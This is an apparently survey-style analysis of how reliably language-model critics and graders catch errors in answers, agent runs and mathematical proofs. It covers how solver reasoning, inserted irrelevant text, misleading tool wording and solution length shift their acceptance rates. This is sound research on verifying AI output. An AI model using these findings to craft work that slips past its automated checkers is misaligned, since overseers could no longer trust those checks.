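Asking critics to be conservative worked best, but two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the average gain. The other eight critics gained only two points on average. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, slightly above its rate without an explanation, and from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct answers. On these figures, its d' stays at 0.64 while c rises from −0.97 to −0.36, so the instruction made this critic stricter without changing its ability to recognize errors.

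Asking critics to work out their own answer first was unlikely to work here, because they had to reply with a single letter and had little or no hidden reasoning in which to solve the problem. In another test, six open-source critics reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. A plain explanation then raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points instead of 14.1, but these critics also rated wrong answers higher to begin with.

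### Showing critics the solver's reasoning in text

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar comparison without images. Ten critics judged the same answers with and without the solver's reasoning, and had to give a verdict without writing out their own. The table covers five of these critics on 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23% correctly. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers, so the rates here are recalculated, and d' and c are computed from them. Each cell gives the figure without the solver's reasoning first, then the figure with it.

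| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | −0.5 → −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 1.3 → 0.9 | −0.9 → −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | −0.4 → −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | −0.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | −0.4 → 0.6 |

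The weaker critics became more lenient and the stronger ones became stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong critics can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, and cite the rise in DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 63.4% to 76.2%. But a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1's d' did not rise, so its accuracy seems to have improved because it became stricter on a set of mostly wrong answers. For all ten critics, the calculated d' is lower with the reasoning than without it. The differences are often small, and only 116 of the answers were correct, so this is weak evidence that the reasoning made the critics worse at recognizing errors, but stronger evidence against a general improvement.

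When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every critic, even the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong.

Weak critics also became more lenient in mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered 500 GSM8K problems and got 94% right. When it judged those answers as the critic, it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong ones without the reasoning and 26 with it. With the reasoning, it also rejected only one of the 470 correct answers, down from 112. Its accuracy therefore rose from 75% to 95%, even though it caught far fewer wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less, accepting 9 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 11 with it.

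These comparisons show or hide the solver's reasoning while holding the answer fixed. The reasoning can reveal a miscalculation or supply a fact that the critic didn't know, so any difference in the results combines the effect of how the reasoning reads with the effect of what it contains.

### Fluency, confidence and typesetting

To test fluency separately, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers without them, 18.4% when they came first, and 39.2% when they came last. Putting the statements first reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, it must have rejected at least 97% of the correct ones.

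The inserted sentences were fluent but disrupted the relevance of the reasoning, much as the mismatched explanations did in JUPE. This weakens Tu and colleagues' interpretation of the result, that natural fluency misleads critics. The published rates also combine right and wrong answers, so the test can't show whether more coherent reasoning helps wrong answers more than right ones. It does show that critics can reject a correct answer because of irrelevant text.

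In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), critics chose between a correct and an incorrect output. Adding confident expressions to the incorrect one made them choose the correct one more often, though stronger critics were less sensitive to such wording. This is evidence against assuming that a confident tone makes wrong work pass, but the models are now old, and the experiment gives no false acceptance rate because critics compared two outputs instead of accepting or rejecting one.

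Neither JUPE nor the experiments by Tu and colleagues varied typesetting or headings by themselves. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this for proofs. A language model rewrites a proof in formal prose, with all its mathematics in LaTeX (the standard typesetting system for mathematics), and must leave every claim unchanged, even those it believes are wrong. If the rewrite preserves the content, any difference between the two versions' marks beyond the ordinary variation between gradings must come from the style.

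### Wording that leaves out a fact

Misleading evidence can also lead a critic to accept a wrong answer. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive with 4,772 documents from 1920. Its search tool fetched at most 20 of them and reported finding 20, without mentioning the rest. Jeffries wrote a false answer claiming that the archive had exactly 20 such documents, then asked three critics whether the tool's output supported it. All three judged the answer supported by this output, but unsupported when the output gave the full total.

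In the test, three critics each judged 40 false answers, ten for each of four kinds of faulty wording. The faulty wording hid the limits of a search, left out the total number of results, presented estimates as exact, or left unclear what an identification number referred to. For the first three kinds, the critics accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the faulty wording and in none with the corrected wording. For identification numbers, acceptances fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30, even though the corrected wording labelled document numbers as such.

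The wording had a large effect, but not because of its polish. The faulty wording left out or misstated facts that a critic needed, so even a careful reader could have accepted the false answers. The corrected wording also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent from a document, and these may have contributed to the reversals. Every answer in this comparison was false, so the comparison can't show whether critics became better at telling true answers from false ones.

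Jeffries also tested whether critics could catch such errors if they knew the missing facts. He took 46 false answers that agents had written after reading faulty output, and collected 92 verdicts for each combination of question and evidence. With only the tool output, critics accepted 96% of the answers when asked if they were supported and 98% when asked if they were correct. With the missing facts added, they still accepted 61% as supported but none as correct, so to reject them all, critics needed both the facts and a question that told them to use those facts.

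### How far this carries over to proofs and programs

In JUPE, a critic can ignore the explanation and compare the answer with the image, but a critic of a proof has to judge the explanation itself. Programs are closer to JUPE because a critic can read the code separately from its comments or the solver's description, though checking code takes different work from checking an image.

The critics in JUPE were also poor at their task. Their d' was about 0.5, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5 on the steps of Hard2Verify, and they had little or no room to reason. The results with blank images suggest that explanations influence a critic more when it can't check the answer. The loss of detection may therefore be smaller than 13 points for a strong critic that reasons at length about a proof, and larger for a weak critic that can't follow the proof.

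Given the GSM8K results, weak critics in mathematics are probably also more willing to accept wrong work when it comes with plausible reasoning. The effect on strong critics could go either way, because those that Tu and colleagues tested became stricter when shown one solver's reasoning and more lenient when shown another's. A direct test would vary only the commentary around the steps of a flawed proof or the code of a faulty program. It would also need correct proofs and programs with the same kinds of commentary, to show whether critics had become more lenient or worse at finding errors.

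## How the length of a solution affects error detection

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, and agents can take more than a hundred steps to finish a task. Critics usually score worse on such long work. They may be accepting more errors, but they may instead be rejecting more correct work or naming the wrong step.

### Long chains of thought in DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, which was built from 1,236 long solutions by three early reasoning models (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Of these solutions, 562 are in mathematics, 373 are in programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), and the longest has 13,246.

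The team first split each solution at its blank lines. This produced too many small steps for people to label, so GPT-4 grouped neighbouring steps into sections that each handle one subtask, such as analyzing the problem or checking a result. The average solution has 16 sections, and the longest has 53. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked each section right or wrong. For each wrong section, they also recorded the first wrong step, explained the mistake and corrected it.

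Before the annotators started, He and colleagues used automatic checks to pick out solutions that were probably wrong. DeltaBench therefore provides little evidence on how often critics reject correct solutions.

The critics were 17 prompted language models and six process reward models, all released by early 2025. Each prompted critic had to list every wrong section. Its score is F1, here the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) and the detection rate.

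He et al. calculate F1 for each solution and average the scores. Unlike balanced F1, this average depends on how common wrong sections are.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1, 40.8%. It detected 57% of the wrong sections, so its false acceptance rate for sections was 43%. Its precision was only 37%. DeepSeek-R1 detected 29% of the wrong sections and o1-preview 28%. False acceptance rates are lower for whole solutions, because one flag is enough to reject a solution. GPT-4 Turbo flagged at least one truly wrong section in 69% of the solutions, so it accepted at most about 31% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-R1 accepted at most about 59%.

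The prompted critics' F1 was clearly lower on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models scored about the same at every length. He et al. suggest that length affects these models less because they score one section at a time, while a prompted critic must evaluate the whole solution at once.

The process reward models' F1 scores were also low to begin with, so they had less room to fall. Two of the six models scored about 3% or less, and the best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2%. These F1 scores also depend heavily on the threshold for flagging a section. He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. When they instead set the threshold at the lowest 5% of all scores, the best model's F1 rose to 46.5%, above GPT-4 Turbo's. They considered this an overestimate, because such a threshold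 makes a model flag a fixed share of sections.

Most critics were best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting strategy errors, where the solver chooses an unsuitable method. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A critic can check a calculation where it appears, but may have to consider the whole problem to see that a method won't work. If long solutions contain more strategy errors, critics would score lower on long solutions for that reason alone.

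### What length does when skill stays the same

Process reward models often check each step of a solution and reject the solution if they flag any step. The one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and accepts the solution if no step scores that low.

Let the critic flag each correct step with probability a and a single faulty step with probability d, all independently. For a solution with n steps, and an error at step k if it is flawed:

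false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − a)^n

false acceptance rate = (1 − d) × (1 − a)^(n − 1)

chance of naming the faulty step = d × (1 − a)^(k − 1)

A correct solution passes only if the critic flags none of its n steps. A solution with one faulty step passes if the critic misses the error and flags none of the other n − 1 steps. To identify faulty step k as the first error, the critic has to flag it without flagging any of the k − 1 steps before it.

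The table uses a = 0.02 and d = 0.5 and puts the error halfway through the solution.

| Steps | False rejection | False acceptance | Faulty step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 42% | 46% |
| 20 | 33% | 34% | 42% |
| 40 | 55% | 23% | 34% |
| 100 | 87% | 7% | 19% |

The critic judges single steps equally well in every row. It accepts fewer of the long flawed solutions because it has more chances to reject them for a wrong reason. When a 40-step solution has its error at step 20, the critic names the right step 34% of the time. It flags an earlier, correct step first 32% of the time, and misses the error but flags a later step 11% of the time. It accepts the solution the other 23% of the time. A critic's location score can therefore fall even if it accepts no more flawed solutions.

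The F1 used for DeltaBench would also fall as solutions get longer, because the extra false flags lower precision. With one wrong section and the same values of a and d, its expected value is 0.47 for a solution with 10 sections and 0.39 for one with 40. This could account for part of the prompted critics' decline. The same calculation applies to process reward models, but their scores stayed level, so something seems to have offset the effect. For example, longer solutions may contain more wrong sections, which would raise precision.

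Under these assumptions, false acceptance can rise with length only if d or a falls, meaning that the critic gets worse at catching the error or flags steps less readily. He et al. describe an example of the latter, in which o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to assume that a solution was correct without examining it thoroughly.

A user who tries to limit false rejections can also raise the false acceptance rate. To keep the false rejection rate at 18% when solutions grow from 10 to 40 steps, the user has to make the critic more lenient, so that it flags only 0.5% of correct steps instead of 2%. Under the signal detection model, this lowers d from 50% to about 30%, and the false acceptance rate rises from 42% to 57%. The critic still tells right steps from wrong ones as well as before, but it has to judge more steps per solution.

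### Where independence fails

Real critics don't flag steps independently. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.7% of correct steps, and solutions averaged 9.3 steps. If those flags were independent, GPT-5 would have rejected about 42% of the correct solutions, but it rejected 14% (six of 42). Many of the correct steps it flagged were probably in flawed solutions, perhaps close to a real error.

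Missed errors cluster too. Llama-3.3-70B missed 90% of the wrong steps on the same test, and flawed solutions had about five wrong steps each. If it had missed each one independently, it would have accepted roughly 59% of those solutions, but it accepted 84%. An error that a critic doesn't understand can affect several steps, and the critic then tends to miss all of them. The formulas therefore show whether each rate rises or falls with length, but probably exaggerate by how much.

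They also assume that there is only one faulty step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids that assumption by labelling everything up to a given point in the solution instead of each step. Once an error occurs, every longer portion contains it, whether or not the later steps are valid in themselves.

### Agent transcripts from 2026

Newer measurements mostly use runs, which are transcripts of an agent's work that record what the agent thought, what it did and what happened at each step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six critics on 1,423 runs. Each critic had to identify the first mistake that human annotators had marked or conclude that there wasn't one.

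The runs came from three sources. BixBench runs analyze biological data and average 9 steps. SWE-bench runs repair real software and average 32 steps. TerminalBench runs carry out command-line tasks and average 34 steps. For whole runs, the table gives the false acceptance rate and then the false rejection rate, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Critic | BixBench | SWE-bench | TerminalBench |
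|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21% / 11% | 18% / 55% | 2% / 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% / 23% | 29% / 48% | 3% / 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% / 6% | 38% / 34% | 7% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% / 0% | 68% / 17% | 8% / 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% / 23% | 34% / 39% | 8% / 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 29% / 19% | 26% / 55% | 16% / 62% |

All six critics rejected more correct runs on SWE-bench and TerminalBench, where runs are longer, than on BixBench, and they identified the first mistake less often. GPT-5.5, for example, identified it in 63% of the flawed runs on BixBench, 22% on SWE-bench and 32% on TerminalBench. Every critic accepted fewer flawed runs on TerminalBench than on BixBench, as the formulas predict when only the length changes. On SWE-bench, four of the six accepted more. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 42% of flawed runs on BixBench and 68% on SWE-bench, so it was either worse at detecting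 software mistakes or less likely to reject a run after detecting one. The sets differ in subject as well as length, so this comparison can't show how much length contributed.

Rahman and colleagues found that the best F1 for detecting flawed runs was 88% on TerminalBench and 70% on SWE-bench, although runs on the two benchmarks are about equally long. Most of this difference reflects how common flawed runs were, because a critic that flagged every run would score 86% on TerminalBench, where 75% of runs were flawed, and 68% on SWE-bench. The difference is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the difficulty of detecting a flawed run doesn't depend on length. They also compared runs within each subject, and found that errors in locating mistakes were largest on the longest runs.

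*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also compared runs from the same source. Twenty models labelled every step of 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. On the longest quarter of runs in each of four datasets, the share of steps they labelled correctly was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and their accuracy at naming the first error, or recognizing that there was none, was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Accuracy generally fell more for smaller open models than for frontier models.

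The formulas can explain why accuracy fell more for finding first errors than for judging single steps, but not why single-step accuracy fell at all. One possible cause is that a larger share of the steps in long runs are wrong. On GAIA, a set of research questions, 59 of the 250 runs had at least eight steps, and 52 of those (88%) failed, compared with 67% of all GAIA runs. Wrong steps made up 63% of the steps in failed GAIA runs but only 12% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues found that even the strongest critics too often judged steps correct. Such a critic loses accuracy as wrong steps become more common, even if its error rates on correct steps and on wrong steps stay the same.

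Other researchers give critics only failed runs, so their results contain no false acceptance rate. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, asked seven recent models to find the critical error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Source of the runs | Average steps | Critical error named |
|---|---|---|
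| Who&When, generated agent teams | 9 | 40% |
| GAIA | 29 | 30% |
| τ²-Bench | 29 | 46% |
| Who&When, hand-built agent teams | 52 | 18% |
| WebShop | 52 | 22% |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 14% |

Critics were less accurate on benchmarks with longer runs, but their accuracy differed by 16 points between GAIA and τ²-Bench, whose runs have the same average length. They were also about as accurate on SWE-Bench Pro as on ALFWorld, whose runs are half as long.

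Longer runs also contain more errors that a critic can mistake for the critical one. Annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run in 50 failed runs, and longer runs had more. The agents later repaired 62% of the noncritical errors. A critic may therefore get no credit for reporting a real error if it isn't the critical one.

Two other studies found similarly low accuracy on long runs. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, used GLM-5.2 and identified the exact faulty step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing methods on long runs, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best of them identified the step where the failure began in 13.2% of cases, and the paper's own method did so in 24.1%.

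Accuracy doesn't always decline as solutions get longer. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no steady relationship between length and accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of two datasets. On the other, finding the exact location of an error became particularly difficult in very long runs.

### Where the error occurs

According to the formulas, a later error is harder to locate because there are more correct steps before it that the critic might wrongly flag. The TRAVERSE runs that Rahman and colleagues used fit this prediction. The median position of the first error was step 14 on SWE-bench and step 7 on TerminalBench, and all six critics located fewer errors on SWE-bench.

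*TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed coding agents, shows the opposite pattern. Depending on the underlying model, it located 19% to 26% of errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those near the middle. The paper's explanation is that after an early error, nearly the whole run follows the same flawed plan, so there is no clear turning point, and the system often picks a later step where the effects first become visible. When the error comes in the middle, the system can compare the steps before and after it.

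In Rahman and colleagues' data, mistakes often led to more mistakes. In software tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A critic that misses an early mistake may therefore get several more chances to notice its consequences. It can then correctly reject the run but identify a later step as the first mistake.

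The usual position of the error also differs between datasets. Fan and colleagues found that many first errors in question-answering tasks occur at step 1, often because the agent calls a tool incorrectly. In τ²-Bench, where agents talk with users, first errors tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request. A critic can therefore get different error-location scores on two sets of equally long runs, even if it judges the steps in both equally well.

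### Longer solutions often belong to harder problems

Solvers tend to write more when they can't solve a problem. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports an extreme example from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model. On hard problems, 88% of its solutions with fewer than 2,000 tokens were correct, compared with 0.6% of those with 10,000 to 25,000.

DeltaBench's length comparison groups solutions only by token count, so the longer groups probably contain harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that critics reject more correct solutions to hard problems, partly because the critics make mistakes when solving the problems themselves. A higher false rejection rate on long solutions could therefore come from harder problems as well as from the extra steps.

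The effect of length on accepted errors is harder to predict. A long attempt at a hard problem may contain a mistake that the critic can't recognize. But reasoning models that get stuck repeat themselves and contradict earlier statements, and those faults may be easier to notice than one wrong assumption in a short solution.

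## Gaps and unjustified claims in mathematical proofs

Most proof problems state the conclusion in advance, so a flawed proof ends with the same conclusion as a sound one, and the critic has to judge the argument leading to it. A wrong assumption in that argument can be hard to notice, even in a short solution. A proof can also fail because it omits something, such as a case the solver never considered, even if every sentence in it is true.

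### What it takes to find an error

*AdvancedMathBench*, a 2026 test of university-level proofs, counts miscalculations, false claims, circular arguments and unjustified leaps as reasoning errors. A critic can find a miscalculation by redoing one line, but a leap often looks like a restatement of something the solver has already shown. Barkallah and colleagues give an example of such a leap from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solver had shown that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d, then argued as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

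Assumption errors are unsupported premises and misapplied theorems. To find them, a critic has to know a theorem's conditions and check each one against the problem. Structural errors are incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps. To notice a missing case, a critic has to work out which cases exist. Seed-OSS-36B failed to do this on Hard2Verify.

A solver makes a strategy-level error when it misreads the problem or proves something other than the required result. One problem in *AdvancedMathBench* is to show that, of all smooth curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. A solver could correctly derive a condition that any shortest curve must satisfy, then show that only the circle satisfies it. This rules out every other curve as the shortest, but it doesn't prove that a shortest curve exists.

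The table shows how often each kind of error occurred in two models' own failed proofs and in the flawed proofs they accepted as critics. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-5.5, then for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model.

| Kind of error | What the critic has to do | Share of failed proofs | Share of accepted flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Compare the statement proved with the one in the problem | 44% / 27% | 10% / 14% |
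| Assumption | Check premises and the conditions of theorems | 13% / 10% | 1% / 2% |
| Reasoning | Redo a calculation or test an inference | 28% / 46% | 66% / 61% |
| Structural | Notice what is missing | 2% / 10% | 22% / 24% |

Structural errors made up a much larger share of the errors that the critics missed than of the models' failures, and assumption errors made up a much smaller share. This suggests that critics miss omissions more often than misapplied theorems. But the two columns describe different sets of proofs, and an automatic critic decided which proofs had failed. If that critic also tends to miss omissions, the failed proofs contain more of them than the table shows.

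### How often critics accept flawed university-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* tests critics on VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs written by language models. It is unrelated to the VerifierBench of Yin and colleagues, which tests checking programs. The problems come from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. The researchers had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check candidate proofs several times and dropped those that were trivial to judge, so the remaining proofs are harder to judge than a random sample would be.

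Experts with doctoral-level training read every proof to the end because the first mistake is often minor. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation.

Each critic gave a verdict and its reasons. The rough score counts only the verdict, while the stricter score also uses gpt-oss-120b to compare the critic's reasons with the experts' analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest balanced F1 on the stricter score, 65.1, and correctly explained what was wrong with 55.8% of the flawed proofs. It rejected some of the others for the wrong reasons, and its false acceptance rate was 29.4%.

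The error rates in this table come from the verdicts alone, and discriminability (d') and the decision criterion (c, lower for a more lenient critic) are calculated from those rates.

| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
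| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 43.0% | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% | 1.5 | −1.1 |

Apart from GPT-5.2, these critics have nearly the same discriminability. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than twice as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but it also rejected far fewer valid ones. Under the signal detection model, if it were strict enough to reject 21% of the valid proofs, it would detect about 75% of the flawed ones, about as many as GPT-5.5 did. Leniency seems to matter more here than it did for the weakest critics on Hard2Verify, although we can't tell from the verdicts whether Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the faults in the flawed proofs it accepted.

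GPT-5.5 accepted fewer flawed proofs than Intern-S2-Preview-35B (112 versus 251) but rejected more valid ones (95 versus 17). In 94 of those 95 rejections, GPT-5.5 treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors.

Models that wrote better proofs were usually better at explaining what was wrong with flawed ones. On 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78. Better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49, though this comes from only 11 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, since it wrote better proofs on these problems than every model except GPT-5.5 but correctly explained the fault in only 47% of the flawed ones.

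Training on experts' judgments can help a critic both detect flawed proofs and accept valid ones. *AdvancedMathBench* trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for giving reasons that agreed with the experts'. The trained critic checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks. On 94 held-out proofs, its detection rate rose from 51.6% to 85.0%, and the share of valid proofs it accepted rose from 76.1% to 79.4%. Its d' rose from about 0.8 to 1.9, so it became better at distinguishing flawed proofs from valid ones, not just stricter. On the same sample, GPT-5.5 detected 80.0% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 63.2% of the valid ones. Part of the trained critic's advantage may come from learning which omissions these experts tolerate.

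### Olympiad proofs with a marking scheme

Contest graders give partial marks, so a critic that imitates them must judge how serious an error is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) tested 20 models on this task, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and inserted errors by hand, so that each solution would lose particular points under the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common kind of error, followed by misapplied theorems. The resulting set, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions that can earn from 0 to 7 points.

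Two experts graded the solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This statistic weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

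No model reached a kappa of 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, with 0.69, when it had a reference solution and the marking scheme and the researchers averaged its marks over 16 attempts. GPT-5 mini did best without either aid, with 0.53. The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance in such a small set, but the models without either aid clearly agreed less with the experts.

The two aids also changed the direction of the errors. With them, 18 of the 20 models marked too high on average, while 11 of the 14 models tested without them marked too low. The table gives averages over single attempts. Bias is the model's mark minus the experts' mark, in points.

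| Grader | Kappa with reference and scheme | Bias | Kappa without | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
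| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 | +0.8 |

Some of the weaker graders agreed more closely with the experts when they had no reference solution or marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each line because the solution superficially matches it. The test's design could strengthen this effect, since each flawed solution is an altered version of a correct one and most of its text resembles the reference. The models might be less generous with proofs that a solver wrote independently.

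These biases are not error rates. Nearly all the solutions contained errors, so marks that are too high suggest that a model accepts flawed proofs, but marks that are too low don't show that it would reject correct ones. It may only have deducted too many points from flawed proofs.

Ospanov and colleagues also had a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument was. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the reference solution and marking scheme, this method reduced its bias from +1.4 to +0.3 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, compared with a majority vote of 16 gradings. Much of the model's over-marking therefore depended on how it reached its mark. But the method needs a reference solution, so it doesn't help with reference-free checking.

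### Strict step-by-step checking of research-level proofs

At research level, a critic may not know the relevant theorems, and there may be no reference solution. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared four ways of checking 21 AI-written proofs for the First Proof challenge, a set of research-level questions. Experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid.

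Three of the methods were fairly ordinary. GPT-5.4 judged the whole proof, the agent Codex read the whole proof under instructions to be strict, or Codex judged one sentence at a time. For the fourth, Sun made the critic write out a full justification for each step:

1. The agent splits the proof into minimal deductions and marks each one "open".
2. For an open step, it writes a more detailed derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It lists what the derivation takes from the proof itself, which outside results it uses, and which routine rules it relies on.
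3. It marks the step "verified" only if the derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It also has to confirm that the result applies.
4. It marks the step "flawed" only if it can identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then reviews the fault, and reopens the step if the objection was only a quibble.
5. It accepts the proof once it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives the review, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

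The agent rejects any proof it can't fully justify, so a proof can fail because of an omission even when every sentence in it is true. The agent also has to follow the solver's approach, since otherwise it could replace a faulty argument with a sound one of its own and then accept the proof.

Sun uses "false positive" for a valid proof that the critic rejects, which is a false rejection here. These are averages over three trials:

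| Method | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 | 23% | 24% |
| Codex, whole proof | 8 | 7.33 | 20% | 33% |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 10% | 18% |
| Strict step-by-step agent | 10 | 8 | 0% | 27% |

A critic got credit for catching an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step, so the false acceptance rates of the ordinary methods may be slightly too high. All three repeatedly accepted one invalid proof by Aletheia, an AI research agent. Sun attributes such failures to rigorous-looking but false claims about unfamiliar mathematics. Critics may rarely miss misapplied theorems in university-level proofs because they know the theorems, an advantage that can disappear in research.

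The ordinary methods also repeatedly rejected some valid proofs, and the strict agent rejected three. Two of the three answered the same question, about a matrix described as positive semidefinite. By definition, such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and the proofs divided by the diagonal entries. Experts accepted this because the matrices used in that field normally have no zeros there. The third proof relied on another unstated convention, that a certain kind of group is always linear. The agent accepted it after receiving the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

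The strict agent and the sentence-by-sentence method both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the extra structure didn't improve overall accuracy. Even with all 10 invalid proofs caught, the underlying false acceptance rate could be as high as about 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun only asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, but he suspects it had learned from public discussion of the First Proof questions. For the other methods, he discarded runs whose logs mentioned the challenge, though GPT-5.4 may still have learned about it in training.

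### Pseudo-formalization

Barkallah and colleagues also make a proof's premises explicit before checking it. Their method, pseudo-formalization, uses two features that make Lean proofs easy to check: every statement has a single meaning, and the proof is divided into parts with stated premises and conclusions. But a pseudo-formal proof is written in ordinary language, so it can use results that nobody has translated into Lean.

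A language model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof. It records which modules rely on which others, and these dependencies must not form a loop, because the argument would then be circular. It also records which assumptions each module inherits, so a definition at the start of a section applies throughout it.

The critic then checks each module separately. It may assume the results that the module uses, but has to check that their conditions hold. In the Olympiad example, the relevant module could rely on the result that S never contains both d and −d, but its proof used the stronger claim about signs. The critic could therefore find the mismatch without rereading the whole solution.

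Another call to the model collects the objections and decides which ones count, following the user's instructions on strictness. This could reduce the kind of false rejection that GPT-5.5 made so often, since a user can tell the model to ignore harmless omissions. The procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

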